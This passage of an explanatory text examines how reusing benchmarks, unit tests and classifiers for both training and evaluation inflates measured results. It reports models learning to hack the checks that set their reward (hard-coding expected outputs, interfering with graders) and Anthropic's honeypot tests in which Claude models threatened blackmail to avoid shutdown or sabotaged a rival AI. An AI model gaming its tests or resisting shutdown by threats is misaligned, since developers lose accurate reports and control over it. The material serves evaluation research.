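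The edit may also remove something useful, because a row of five letters makes the final choice easy to find and a reward model should favour answers that follow instructions. All five models got worse, so some of the flagship's drop probably has nothing to do with contamination. The flagship could have learned to rely on this kind of formatting from other data with similar instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly warns that an unstable score on slightly altered benchmark questions does not confirm contamination.

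The flagship's drop looks less unusual when measured as a share of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50 per cent. The flagship lost about 45 per cent of that advantage. The other two V2 models lost 19 and 30 per cent, but the 2024 models, which started with a much smaller advantage, lost 60 per cent or more.

Wang also considered the base model. The Llama 3.1 version of V2 scored 6.4 points higher on average than the newer Qwen3 version trained on the same data, perhaps because Llama had already seen benchmark material. But the base model cannot explain why the flagship lost so much more than the sibling built on the same Llama model. The main difference between those two was the added data with swapped labels, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge they did not check rigorously.

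### The Skywork team's evidence

Liu and colleagues describe two rounds of decontamination for V2. They first deleted any training example that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. They then ran a stricter check for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, using a large Qwen model to separate real overlaps from common phrases. This check found no real contamination among the new matches.

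They also report results that do not depend on the public reward model benchmarks. On a private set of comparisons, the Llama sibling matched people's choices 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o. When they used it to train a fine-tuned Llama model with reinforcement learning, that model's average on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. With the best of the 2024 Skywork reward models, the average rose only to 34.4.

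These results make it likely that V2 was a real improvement. But both tests used only the sibling, so they don't show whether the flagship's additional lead was real.

### Why word matching misses paraphrases

A search for shared word sequences works well on copied text, but small edits can defeat it. A 20-word question contains eight 13-word sequences, and changing one word near the middle can break all eight because they all include the middle words. A search for seven-word sequences is harder to evade, but changing the seventh and fourteenth words leaves three unchanged stretches of six words, which are too short to match.

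A paraphrase can avoid a match altogether. Take these two versions of a made-up problem:

- "A train leaves at noon and travels at 60 miles per hour. How far has it gone by three o'clock?"
- "Setting off at midday, a locomotive covers a mile every minute. What distance does it cover in three hours?"

Both questions have the answer 180 miles, but they share no three-word sequence. Wang adds that a search can miss a multiple-choice question if someone shuffles or relabels the options.

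Shorter sequences catch more edited copies but also raise more false alarms. A plain seven-word search would match any two prompts that begin "I want you to act as a", whatever role comes next. Even with 13-word sequences, Liu and colleagues found that about 23 per cent of the flagged examples were false alarms. Using an AI model to review the matches can remove false alarms, but it cannot find paraphrases the search missed.

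*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of Nvidia models, describes how an AI judge found benchmark material in their training data. Some problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 appeared in Chinese translation, and a few of these asked for a quantity calculated from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Reinforcement learning prompt sets contained benchmark questions in several languages, sometimes with different numbers. Other training problems required the answer to a benchmark question as an intermediate step. Training on such material can teach a model the answer to a benchmark question even though the question and the training problem share almost no wording.

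### A benchmark built on unseen prompts

Benchmark designers can use unpublished prompts instead of trying to remove every overlap from the training data. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70 per cent of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent rather than 50. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, both because the task is harder and because the prompts are new.

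RewardBench 2 also provides another check on the 2024 Skywork models. Cleaning the data lowered their scores more on its fresh prompts than on RewardBench, the opposite of what we would expect if overlap had helped the originals on RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, the score fell from 75.8 to 75.3 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 73.1 to 71.7 for the smaller one. The V2 models did much better, with Liu and colleagues reporting 84.1 for the Llama version and 86.5 for the flagship. RewardBench 2 came out only about a month before V2, so its new prompts are unlikely to have been in the training data. These scores are therefore some of the best evidence that the flagship's gains were not all due to contamination.

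That protection is temporary because Malik and colleagues published their prompts and answers, so later developers can train on them. Wang proposes keeping some benchmark data private, or training the same language model with each reward model and comparing the results, though the second option would be expensive.

### Benchmark rank and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, lead to better language models. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, choosing among 16 answers to each question from seven evaluations. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide for this use.

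The benchmark scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. The team trained Tulu 3 8B, a fine-tuned Ai2 model, using PPO with 17 different reward models, and measured the results on nine tasks. The model's average started at 54.1. Very weak reward models produced worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to around 60.3, the level Ai2 had reached with DPO.

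Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this and often failed to improve the policy at all. The team had built them from Meta's Llama Instruct model instead of Ai2's Tulu models. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained only on Skywork data but the policy was trained on prompts from Tulu's preference data. This fits the earlier suggestion that familiar prompts can make a reward model more reliable, though the two datasets differ in much more than their prompts.

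A lead of a few points on a reward model benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a developer planning to use reinforcement learning, even when the benchmark is free of contamination. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers follow the top-ranked reward model's training recipe rather than simply download the model, and that they start from a model of the same lineage as the one they want to improve.

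## Unit tests used as both reward and proof of success

A computer can run a program and check its output, so coding models seem to need neither a reward model nor a judge. A unit test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. In reinforcement learning on code, a suite of tests runs on each program the model writes, and the model gets a reward when the program passes.

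A unit test suite covers only a few of the inputs a program may receive. When someone writes a program to solve a problem, passing a few well-chosen tests is fair evidence that it also works on other inputs. The evidence is weaker when the program comes from a model trained with those tests as its reward, because training favours any program that passes them, whether or not it works on other inputs. A developer who then reports the pass rate on the same tests is reporting the reward a second time, so any inflation in the score goes undetected.

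### Three programs with the same score

Suppose the task is to return the median of three numbers. The visible tests expect 2 for the input (1, 2, 3), 5 for (4, 5, 9) and 7 for (2, 7, 8). One program stores these three answers and returns 0 for anything else. Another always returns the second number. A third sorts the numbers and returns the middle one.

A developer now runs two hidden test suites. The person who wrote the visible tests also wrote the first suite, and again listed the numbers in ascending order: (3, 4, 6), (10, 20, 30), (1, 5, 8) and (2, 3, 9). Someone else wrote the second suite: (3, 1, 2), (9, 4, 5), (6, 2, 7) and (8, 6, 1).

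| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests, same author | Hidden tests, different author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores three answers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Returns the second number | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Sorts the numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three programs earn the full reward, so the reward does not favor the correct one. The program that stores answers fails on almost any new input, while the one that returns the second number fails only on new kinds of input.

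### Patches that fit the tests

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. Many repair tools try edits to a faulty program until it passes every test in a given set. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) found that most earlier evaluations of such tools had not judged the patches independently of the tests used to build them.

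Researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. The researchers created the other with an automatic tool, adding tests by hand where needed, to exercise every branch of a model solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers judged the patches with the other suite.

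GenProg and TrpAutoRepair each found a patch for nearly 60 per cent of the programs they tried to repair. Every patch passed all the tests it was built with, by definition. On the independent tests, the median patch for both tools passed 75 per cent, so at least half of the patches failed one or more. The average pass rates were 68.7 per cent for GenProg and 72.1 per cent for TrpAutoRepair. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

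In one assignment, students wrote a program to find the median of three numbers. One student's program passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg used the generated tests to produce a patch that passed all six, but the patched program passed only five of the instructor's tests. The program looked repaired on the generated tests, although it had got worse. Many of those tests repeated a number, as in (0, 0, 1), and this hid faults in the program's logic. Across the dataset, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones.

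These tools edited code by deleting lines or inserting copies of lines from elsewhere in the same program, so their failure rates are weak evidence about language models.

### Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems

A more recent benchmark makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and kept 113 others for evaluation. They deliberately left a flaw in the training environment that let a solution influence the check that determined its reward. A solution counts as hacked if it passes that check but fails the full ground-truth tests, which the model cannot influence.

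Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79 per cent of the time on the evaluation problems. When trained without the flaw, the same model hacked about 0 per cent of the time, so the behaviour came from the reward.

In another 14 per cent of answers, the trained model solved the problem correctly but interfered with the check anyway. These figures show roughly what a developer would have seen with each score. The results are ranges because the remaining 7 per cent of answers could have been right or wrong.

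| Score on the evaluation problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model could influence | about 12% | 93–100% |
| Full ground-truth tests | about 12% | 14–21% |

Training looks very successful by the first score, but by the second the model improved by at most nine points. Testing on new problems would not have helped a developer who had only the flawed check, because the 93 per cent already comes from problems the model had not trained on. The full tests reveal the hacking and can also be used to filter out hacked solutions during training.

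The definition of hacking excludes the 14 per cent of answers that were correct but still interfered with the check. Counting attempts as well as successes gives a rate of 93 per cent, which better reflects what the model had learned to do.

Other small models can lose most of their coding ability in this kind of environment. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports hacking rates of 99.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 78.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B after training. The share of LeetCode problems they really solved at the first attempt had fallen to 1.2 and 1.9 per cent, respectively.

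### Runs in which little hacking appeared

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, reports that models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their checks, along with one secure check for comparison. It trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of reinforcement learning.

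EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between scores on the flawed and secure checks. In one example run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of it wasn't hacking in the intended sense. The model had tried to solve the task but written faulty code, and the flawed check had too few tests to catch the faults. A gap between two test suites therefore shows that the weaker one overstates success, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

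The two sets of results are compatible. The LeetCode benchmark had the same flaw in every problem, so a model that discovered it once could exploit it throughout, whereas EleutherAI spread its flaws over 26 types. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 types, Qwen 3 32B exploited the other 13 unprompted less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

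Training settings also affect how soon a model starts hacking its tests. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran reinforcement learning on LeetCode problems 325 times and recorded when at least half of a model's answers were hacks. With the same starting model, this point moved considerably when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts at each. Arranging problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and more attempts per problem brought it on sooner. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach the halfway point first. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed, so the absence of hacking in one run is only weak evidence about the next.

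### Accepted solutions that fail stronger tests

Weak tests also inflate scores when no one has deliberately left a flaw. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent edits a project's code, and the benchmark accepts the edit, called a patch, if it passes tests that come mostly from the project. The project's developers wrote the newest of these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every possible solution.

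In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. They first had GPT-5 write tests for the parts of the code affected by the fix, including lines that earlier tests had never run. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject any that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 per cent) of the 11,041 patches that the original benchmark had accepted from its 30 highest-scoring agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

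In one case, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

Stronger tests can also reject valid fixes. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the original fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 problems still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15 per cent of the total, so the finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

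The team retested only patches that had already passed, so the new scores could only go down. Existing tests sometimes also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from a project's own fix can be too strict, for the same reason that they can be too weak. The 62.2 per cent figure therefore corrects for wrongly accepted patches but not for wrongly rejected ones.

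The ranking changed more than in the contamination studies described earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new scores. The original top five were within 2.4 points of each other and lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, so modest differences in how much each agent had benefited from weak tests were enough to reorder them.

Passing even a very thorough suite is not the same as producing code that a project would accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers care about more than whether the code works, and the agents had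 no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so METR's figure is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong.

Yu and colleagues' results show that a developer who used the original tests as a reward for agents like these would reinforce about one wrong patch for every four that pass closer checking. The results do not show that the agents were hacking. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewards for passing tests encourage shallow solutions, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

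### Hidden tests with the same blind spots

Some hidden suites are weak because one process produced all the tests. LiveCodeBench, the set of contest problems that Amazon's team used for Rufus-Air, uses language models to generate many test inputs and a correct solution to produce the expected outputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode's own judge. The judge found errors in 20 per cent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 per cent of those to hard ones.

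Writing more tests of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a particular bug, and ρ the average correlation between tests in whether they catch it. Ma and colleagues use the approximation that n such tests are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. However many tests the developer adds, the chance of catching the bug then approaches

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

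instead of 1. For example, if p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, ten tests catch the bug about 31 per cent of the time, 100 tests 40 per cent, and 1,000 tests 41 per cent. Ten independent tests would catch it 65 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues saw detection level off in a similar way in their experiments.

Unit tests tend to have gaps in predictable places. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four language models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and left unusual values and error handling unchecked. If a developer has one of these models write both the visible and the hidden tests, the two suites will probably omit the same cases. Tests written by people show the same bias, so having a person write the hidden suite isn't enough unless that person looks for different cases.

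A new kind of test can reveal more than additional tests of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, with a respected suite of more than 900 test programs as its target, and the compiler passed them all. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) then ran it on 299 hidden tests, and it passed 83.3 per cent. It handled more than 97 per cent of the valid programs correctly, so another large batch of valid programs would have revealed very little. But 61 of the hidden tests contained invalid programs that a compiler should reject, which the original suite had never tested for, and the compiler accepted most of them.

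SpecBench has 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests mostly check combinations of features that the written specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues call any shortfall on the hidden tests a "reward hacking gap". The name is too broad, since Claude's compiler involved no gaming and deliberate exploits were rare among the agents they studied. Some shortfalls came from a lack of feedback. When the team added tests of combined features to the visible suite for a database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, probably because the agents couldn't satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

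### Using hidden tests to choose

Selecting programs by their test scores can favour hacks even without training. In one SpecBench run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later attempt stored the expected outputs for the visible tests, and passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept whichever candidate had the best visible score, so it chose the program with the stored outputs.

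Choosing by the hidden score would have kept the real compiler, but it would have turned the hidden tests into a validation set. A developer might run 20 versions of a model on 100 hidden problems. If each version has a true success rate of 80 per cent and their mistakes are independent, the best will score about 87 or 88 per cent by luck. The inflation is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same problems, as related models often do.

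Even when the tests are secret, a developer who sees the scores can adjust a program to them. The students in the 2015 repair study could submit their homework as often as they liked, and they learned only how many of the instructor's tests it passed. Their final programs still failed some of the independent tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' results and those of the repair tools. Some of these failures were probably ordinary mistakes that the instructor's tests didn't cover, so the study can't show how many resulted from adjusting to the score.

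Yu and colleagues propose using their strengthened tests as training signals. This would probably improve the reward, because many wrong patches would no longer be rewarded, but the developer could no longer use those tests as independent evidence. Holding back half of the tests would reveal memorised answers, but it would be less likely to reveal a type of error that the procedure overlooks, because GPT-5 wrote both halves in the same way. For the final evaluation, the developer would need tests from another source, such as maintainers who had read the original problem but not the strengthened tests.

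## One classifier used to filter training data and to measure the result

Developers often clean training data with a classifier, a program that labels each text as acceptable or harmful. They remove the texts it flags, train a model on the rest, and then run the same classifier on the model's answers to check whether the cleaning worked. If the classifier can't recognise some kind of harmful text, it leaves that kind in the training data and also misses it in the model's answers.

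Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 documents are abusive. The classifier recognises open insults but misses veiled ones. It also flags some harmless documents because they mention gay people, a subject that came up often in the abusive comments it learned from.

| | Flagged and removed | Passed and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 800 (open insults) | 200 (veiled insults) |
| Harmless | 450 | 8,550 |

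The developer trains on the 8,750 documents that passed, of which 200 (2.3 per cent) are abusive. If the model's answers have the same make-up, 23 in every 1,000 will contain veiled insults, and the classifier will flag none of them. The filter cut the share of abusive text from 10 to 2.3 per cent, but by the classifier's own count, the share fell from 12.5 per cent to zero. Removing 450 harmless documents also counts as an improvement by that measure, although it may make the model write less well about gay people.

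This happens only if the classifier keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of text. If it missed one abusive text in five at random, it would flag about 18 of the 23 abusive answers, and the developer would notice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, warns that a classifier that misses harmful content in a live product will also miss it during development. It suggests using a larger, slower classifier to clean data. That helps only if the larger classifier doesn't miss the same kinds of text.

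### What people found after toxicity scores fell

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem with Perspective API, a widely used classifier from the company Jigsaw. It estimates the probability that people would find a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The team scored a large collection of web text with it, removed documents above a chosen threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The strictest threshold kept only 22 per cent of the documents.

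Perspective API also scored the models' continuations. Each model wrote 25 for each prompt, and the table shows the share of prompts for which at least one scored above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 87 | 44 |
| Strictest training filter | 41 | 17 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 |
| Both filters | 8 | 1 |

To filter outputs, the team had the model generate up to four continuations and looked for one with a very low toxicity score. They scored the continuations with a classifier other than Perspective API, to avoid using the same one for both filtering and evaluation. But they filtered the training data with Perspective API because it matched the evaluation most closely.

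At least three people then judged each of 300 continuations per model. Their average toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores, so the filters had made the models less toxic. But after strong filtering, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

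False alarms make up a larger share of flagged text as real toxicity becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. About nine in ten flags are correct if 10 per cent of all texts are toxic, but fewer than three in ten are correct if only 0.5 per cent are toxic. A developer who keeps pushing the score down may then remove more harmless text than toxic text.

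In this study, the errors people found made the filtered models look more toxic than they were, the opposite of what happens with the veiled insults. However, the team deliberately chose many high-scoring continuations for people to judge. They corrected the averages for this, but people still had fewer low-scoring continuations to check for toxicity the classifier had missed.

### The cost to text about minority groups

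Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text about or by some minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, which is higher when a model gives the actual words a lower probability. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans.

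A toxicity score can't detect this kind of damage, and it can also misrepresent differences between dialects. When the team used the tweets as prompts for the most strictly filtered model, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22 per cent of the African-American English prompts and 14 per cent of the others. Human ratings of 100 continuations for each dialect showed no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04.

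A filter can also do damage that barely changes the loss. Suppose an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. The filter can then lower the model's probability of producing that text by a factor of at most 1/ε, so for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. If a filter blocked 99 out of 100 texts about female actors, the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by no more than 0.046, even though the model would almost never produce such texts. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small change in loss does not show that a filter is unbiased.

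### Checking a filter with other classifiers and with people

Using a second classifier to measure the result reduces the overlap between filtering and measurement, but the two classifiers may detect different things. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people. One harm classifier flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that another had flagged. If a model passes the first classifier and fails the second, the second may have caught harm that the first missed, or it may have a broader definition of harm.

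All five filters designed to catch harmful language removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. One list of banned words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Some of this difference may not be error, because pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

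Human labels can help a developer choose a classifier. Volunteers labelled a sample of the fine-tuning data for the Apertus language models, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The developers tested several classifiers against these labels and chose one to label the whole dataset.

An audit of flagged documents can reveal a classifier's false alarms, but not the harmful documents it misses. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced a classifier that rates web documents on a six-level scale of harm. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe category and found that only 2.7 per cent belonged there and 61 per cent were benign, including source code and safety data sheets. The audit did not cover harmful documents that the classifier rated as safe, which would get past both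 the filter and the final check. To miss fewer of these, *Safety Pretraining* scores each document with two classifiers and uses the higher score, although this can also add false alarms.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, provides a more direct test of reusing a classifier. The researchers used the classifier LlavaGuard to label 7.94 million training images, and it flagged 1.2 per cent as unsafe. They trained one model on all the images and another without the flagged ones, then gave both models 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard flagged 20.6 per cent of the first model's images and 16.6 per cent of the second's.

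The model trained on the filtered images also scored as safer on three other classifiers, but estimates of its unsafe rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent, depending on the classifier. The evidence that filtering helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

In the example with veiled insults, the classifier flagged none of the model's answers because they had the same composition as the filtered training data. Here LlavaGuard flagged one generated image in six, even though the model had trained only on images LlavaGuard had passed. The filter may have missed some unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that all four classifiers had classified as safe. LlavaGuard still flagged 13.6 per cent of that model's images, so missed images could explain only a small part of the problem. The team suspects that the models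 combine individually safe elements into unsafe pictures.

They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive images that had all passed the four classifiers. This raised the unsafe rate of the model trained without flagged images from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, perhaps because fine-tuning made it better at producing realistic images.

### Honest solutions that increased reward hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports a similar result for code. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to treat the input in the wrong test as a special case, and the researchers counted this as a hack. They then built a training set as follows:

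1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases. With this instruction, it hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. They generated ten solutions per problem, used an AI judge to select honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but deleted the instruction to pass the tests.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the researchers trained on the same solutions but kept the instruction. The increase therefore depended on removing the instruction, which made the reasoning look like the model's response to an ordinary request.

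In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the test, then wrote a correct program. The judge was right to label the solution honest, because the label covered only the program. But fine-tuning makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning about getting around the test.

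Some made-up numbers show how this could increase hacking in one model and reduce it in another. Suppose training makes a model more likely to think about special cases but less likely to use them once it has thought of them.

| Model | Thinks about special cases | Uses them after thinking of them | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Rarely hacks, after training | 40% | 25% | 10% |
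| Often hacks, before training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Often hacks, after training | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

This comparison also addresses another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. That effect is usually weak between different models, so it probably can't explain the whole result, but it may have contributed to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

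One reader objected that the AI judge might have let some hacks into the training set. The lead researcher replied that the set had only 146 examples, and that a manual check of many of them found two or three hacks the judge had missed, which were then removed. The team had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and one with a special case. That version needed no judge, so missed hacks are unlikely to explain the effect.

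The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the instruction left in. Another reader pointed out that this comparison is misleading, because a model trained on hacks it was told to write may learn only to follow the instruction. Training on hacks with the instruction removed produced the most hacking.

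The experiment covers one kind of coding task, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models. They also did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of their explanation.

A developer could also filter the reasoning with a second classifier that looks for plans to cheat. The final check for such plans would then need a different method, because this classifier would again miss the plans it missed during filtering.

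### Choosing training text that resembles a benchmark

Developers can also use a benchmark to decide which text to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one such method for web text. The method ranks a sample of ten million documents by their similarity to each benchmark question, then scores each document by its best rank for any question. The developer trains a small classifier to predict which documents score highest and uses it to select about a tenth of the full collection.

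The researchers compared models with 7 billion parameters on ten standard benchmarks and 39 others. DCLM-Baseline, an established filter, selects text that resembles certain explanations and instruction-following examples.

| Text selected to resemble | Ten standard benchmarks (%) | 39 other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
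| DCLM-Baseline's examples | 64.8 | 46.3 |

A model trained on text selected to resemble the ten standard benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher on those benchmarks than a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, but 2.1 points lower on the others. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would pick the model that does worse on a much wider range of tasks.

Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. The researchers selected text using the benchmarks' training questions and removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. In smaller runs, selecting with the test questions raised the average only from 62.3 to 62.4 per cent, and skipping the removal step raised it only to 62.5. But a benchmark's training and test questions are of the same kind, so keeping them separate does not show whether the model has improved at anything else.

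Targeting fewer benchmarks led to larger trade-offs. Selecting text only for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rather than for all ten benchmarks raised the HellaSwag score from 59.9 to 61.5 per cent. But it lowered the score on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, from 40.4 to 15.6 per cent.

This kind of targeting makes sense if the benchmark closely matches the work the model will do. It can also produce a good general model if the developer targets a wide range of benchmarks and tests on different ones. Selecting text for the 39 other benchmarks gave a slightly better score than DCLM-Baseline on the ten standard ones, which played no part in the selection. Targeting one to five benchmarks improved scores on the standard ten only a little, but scores rose steadily as more benchmarks were added. The 46.4 per cent in the table is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the text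 using all the available questions from those 39 benchmarks.

If a developer selects training text to resemble a benchmark, a model's score on that benchmark is no longer good evidence of its general ability. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to filters that don't target a benchmark directly. DCLM-Baseline's developers chose its examples by testing candidates against benchmarks, so models trained on it may score somewhat higher on those benchmarks than on unrelated tasks.

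## Training Claude on scenarios modelled on its own safety test

Developers can train a model to behave well in the kind of situation a safety test presents without training on the test's own items. Anthropic did this with two of its Claude models in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later compared this training with other ways of reaching the same score.

The test consists of honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. In the best-known one, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to reveal the affair. Two other sets of scenarios test whether the model will sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often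 chose the harmful option, as did other companies' models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report released with that model, the company had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail on a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training was conversations without tools, so it taught the model little about acting on its own. They think that in a honeypot Claude fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail came from a broader weakness that training against blackmail alone might not fix.

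### From 22 per cent to 1 per cent

The team first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, each of which gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. An AI judge then discarded the responses in which the model chose the unethical option, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Although every training transcript showed an AI turning down an unethical opportunity, the average rate of misbehaviour on the three sets of honeypots in the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

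Filtering the responses with Claude's preference model, the reward model from its ordinary training, was even less effective. The team thinks this model had as much uncertainty as Claude about the right behaviour in these situations. If so, reusing it as a filter carried an error from Claude's earlier training into the data meant to correct it.

The team then added instructions at the start of each scenario to change how the model wrote its responses. In the most effective version, the team told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The team deleted these instructions before training. The transcripts contained the same decisions as before but more discussion of the ethics behind them, and training on them reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3 per cent. The model seems to have learned from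 the reasoning as well as the decisions, as in the earlier experiment in which training on honest coding solutions increased hacking.

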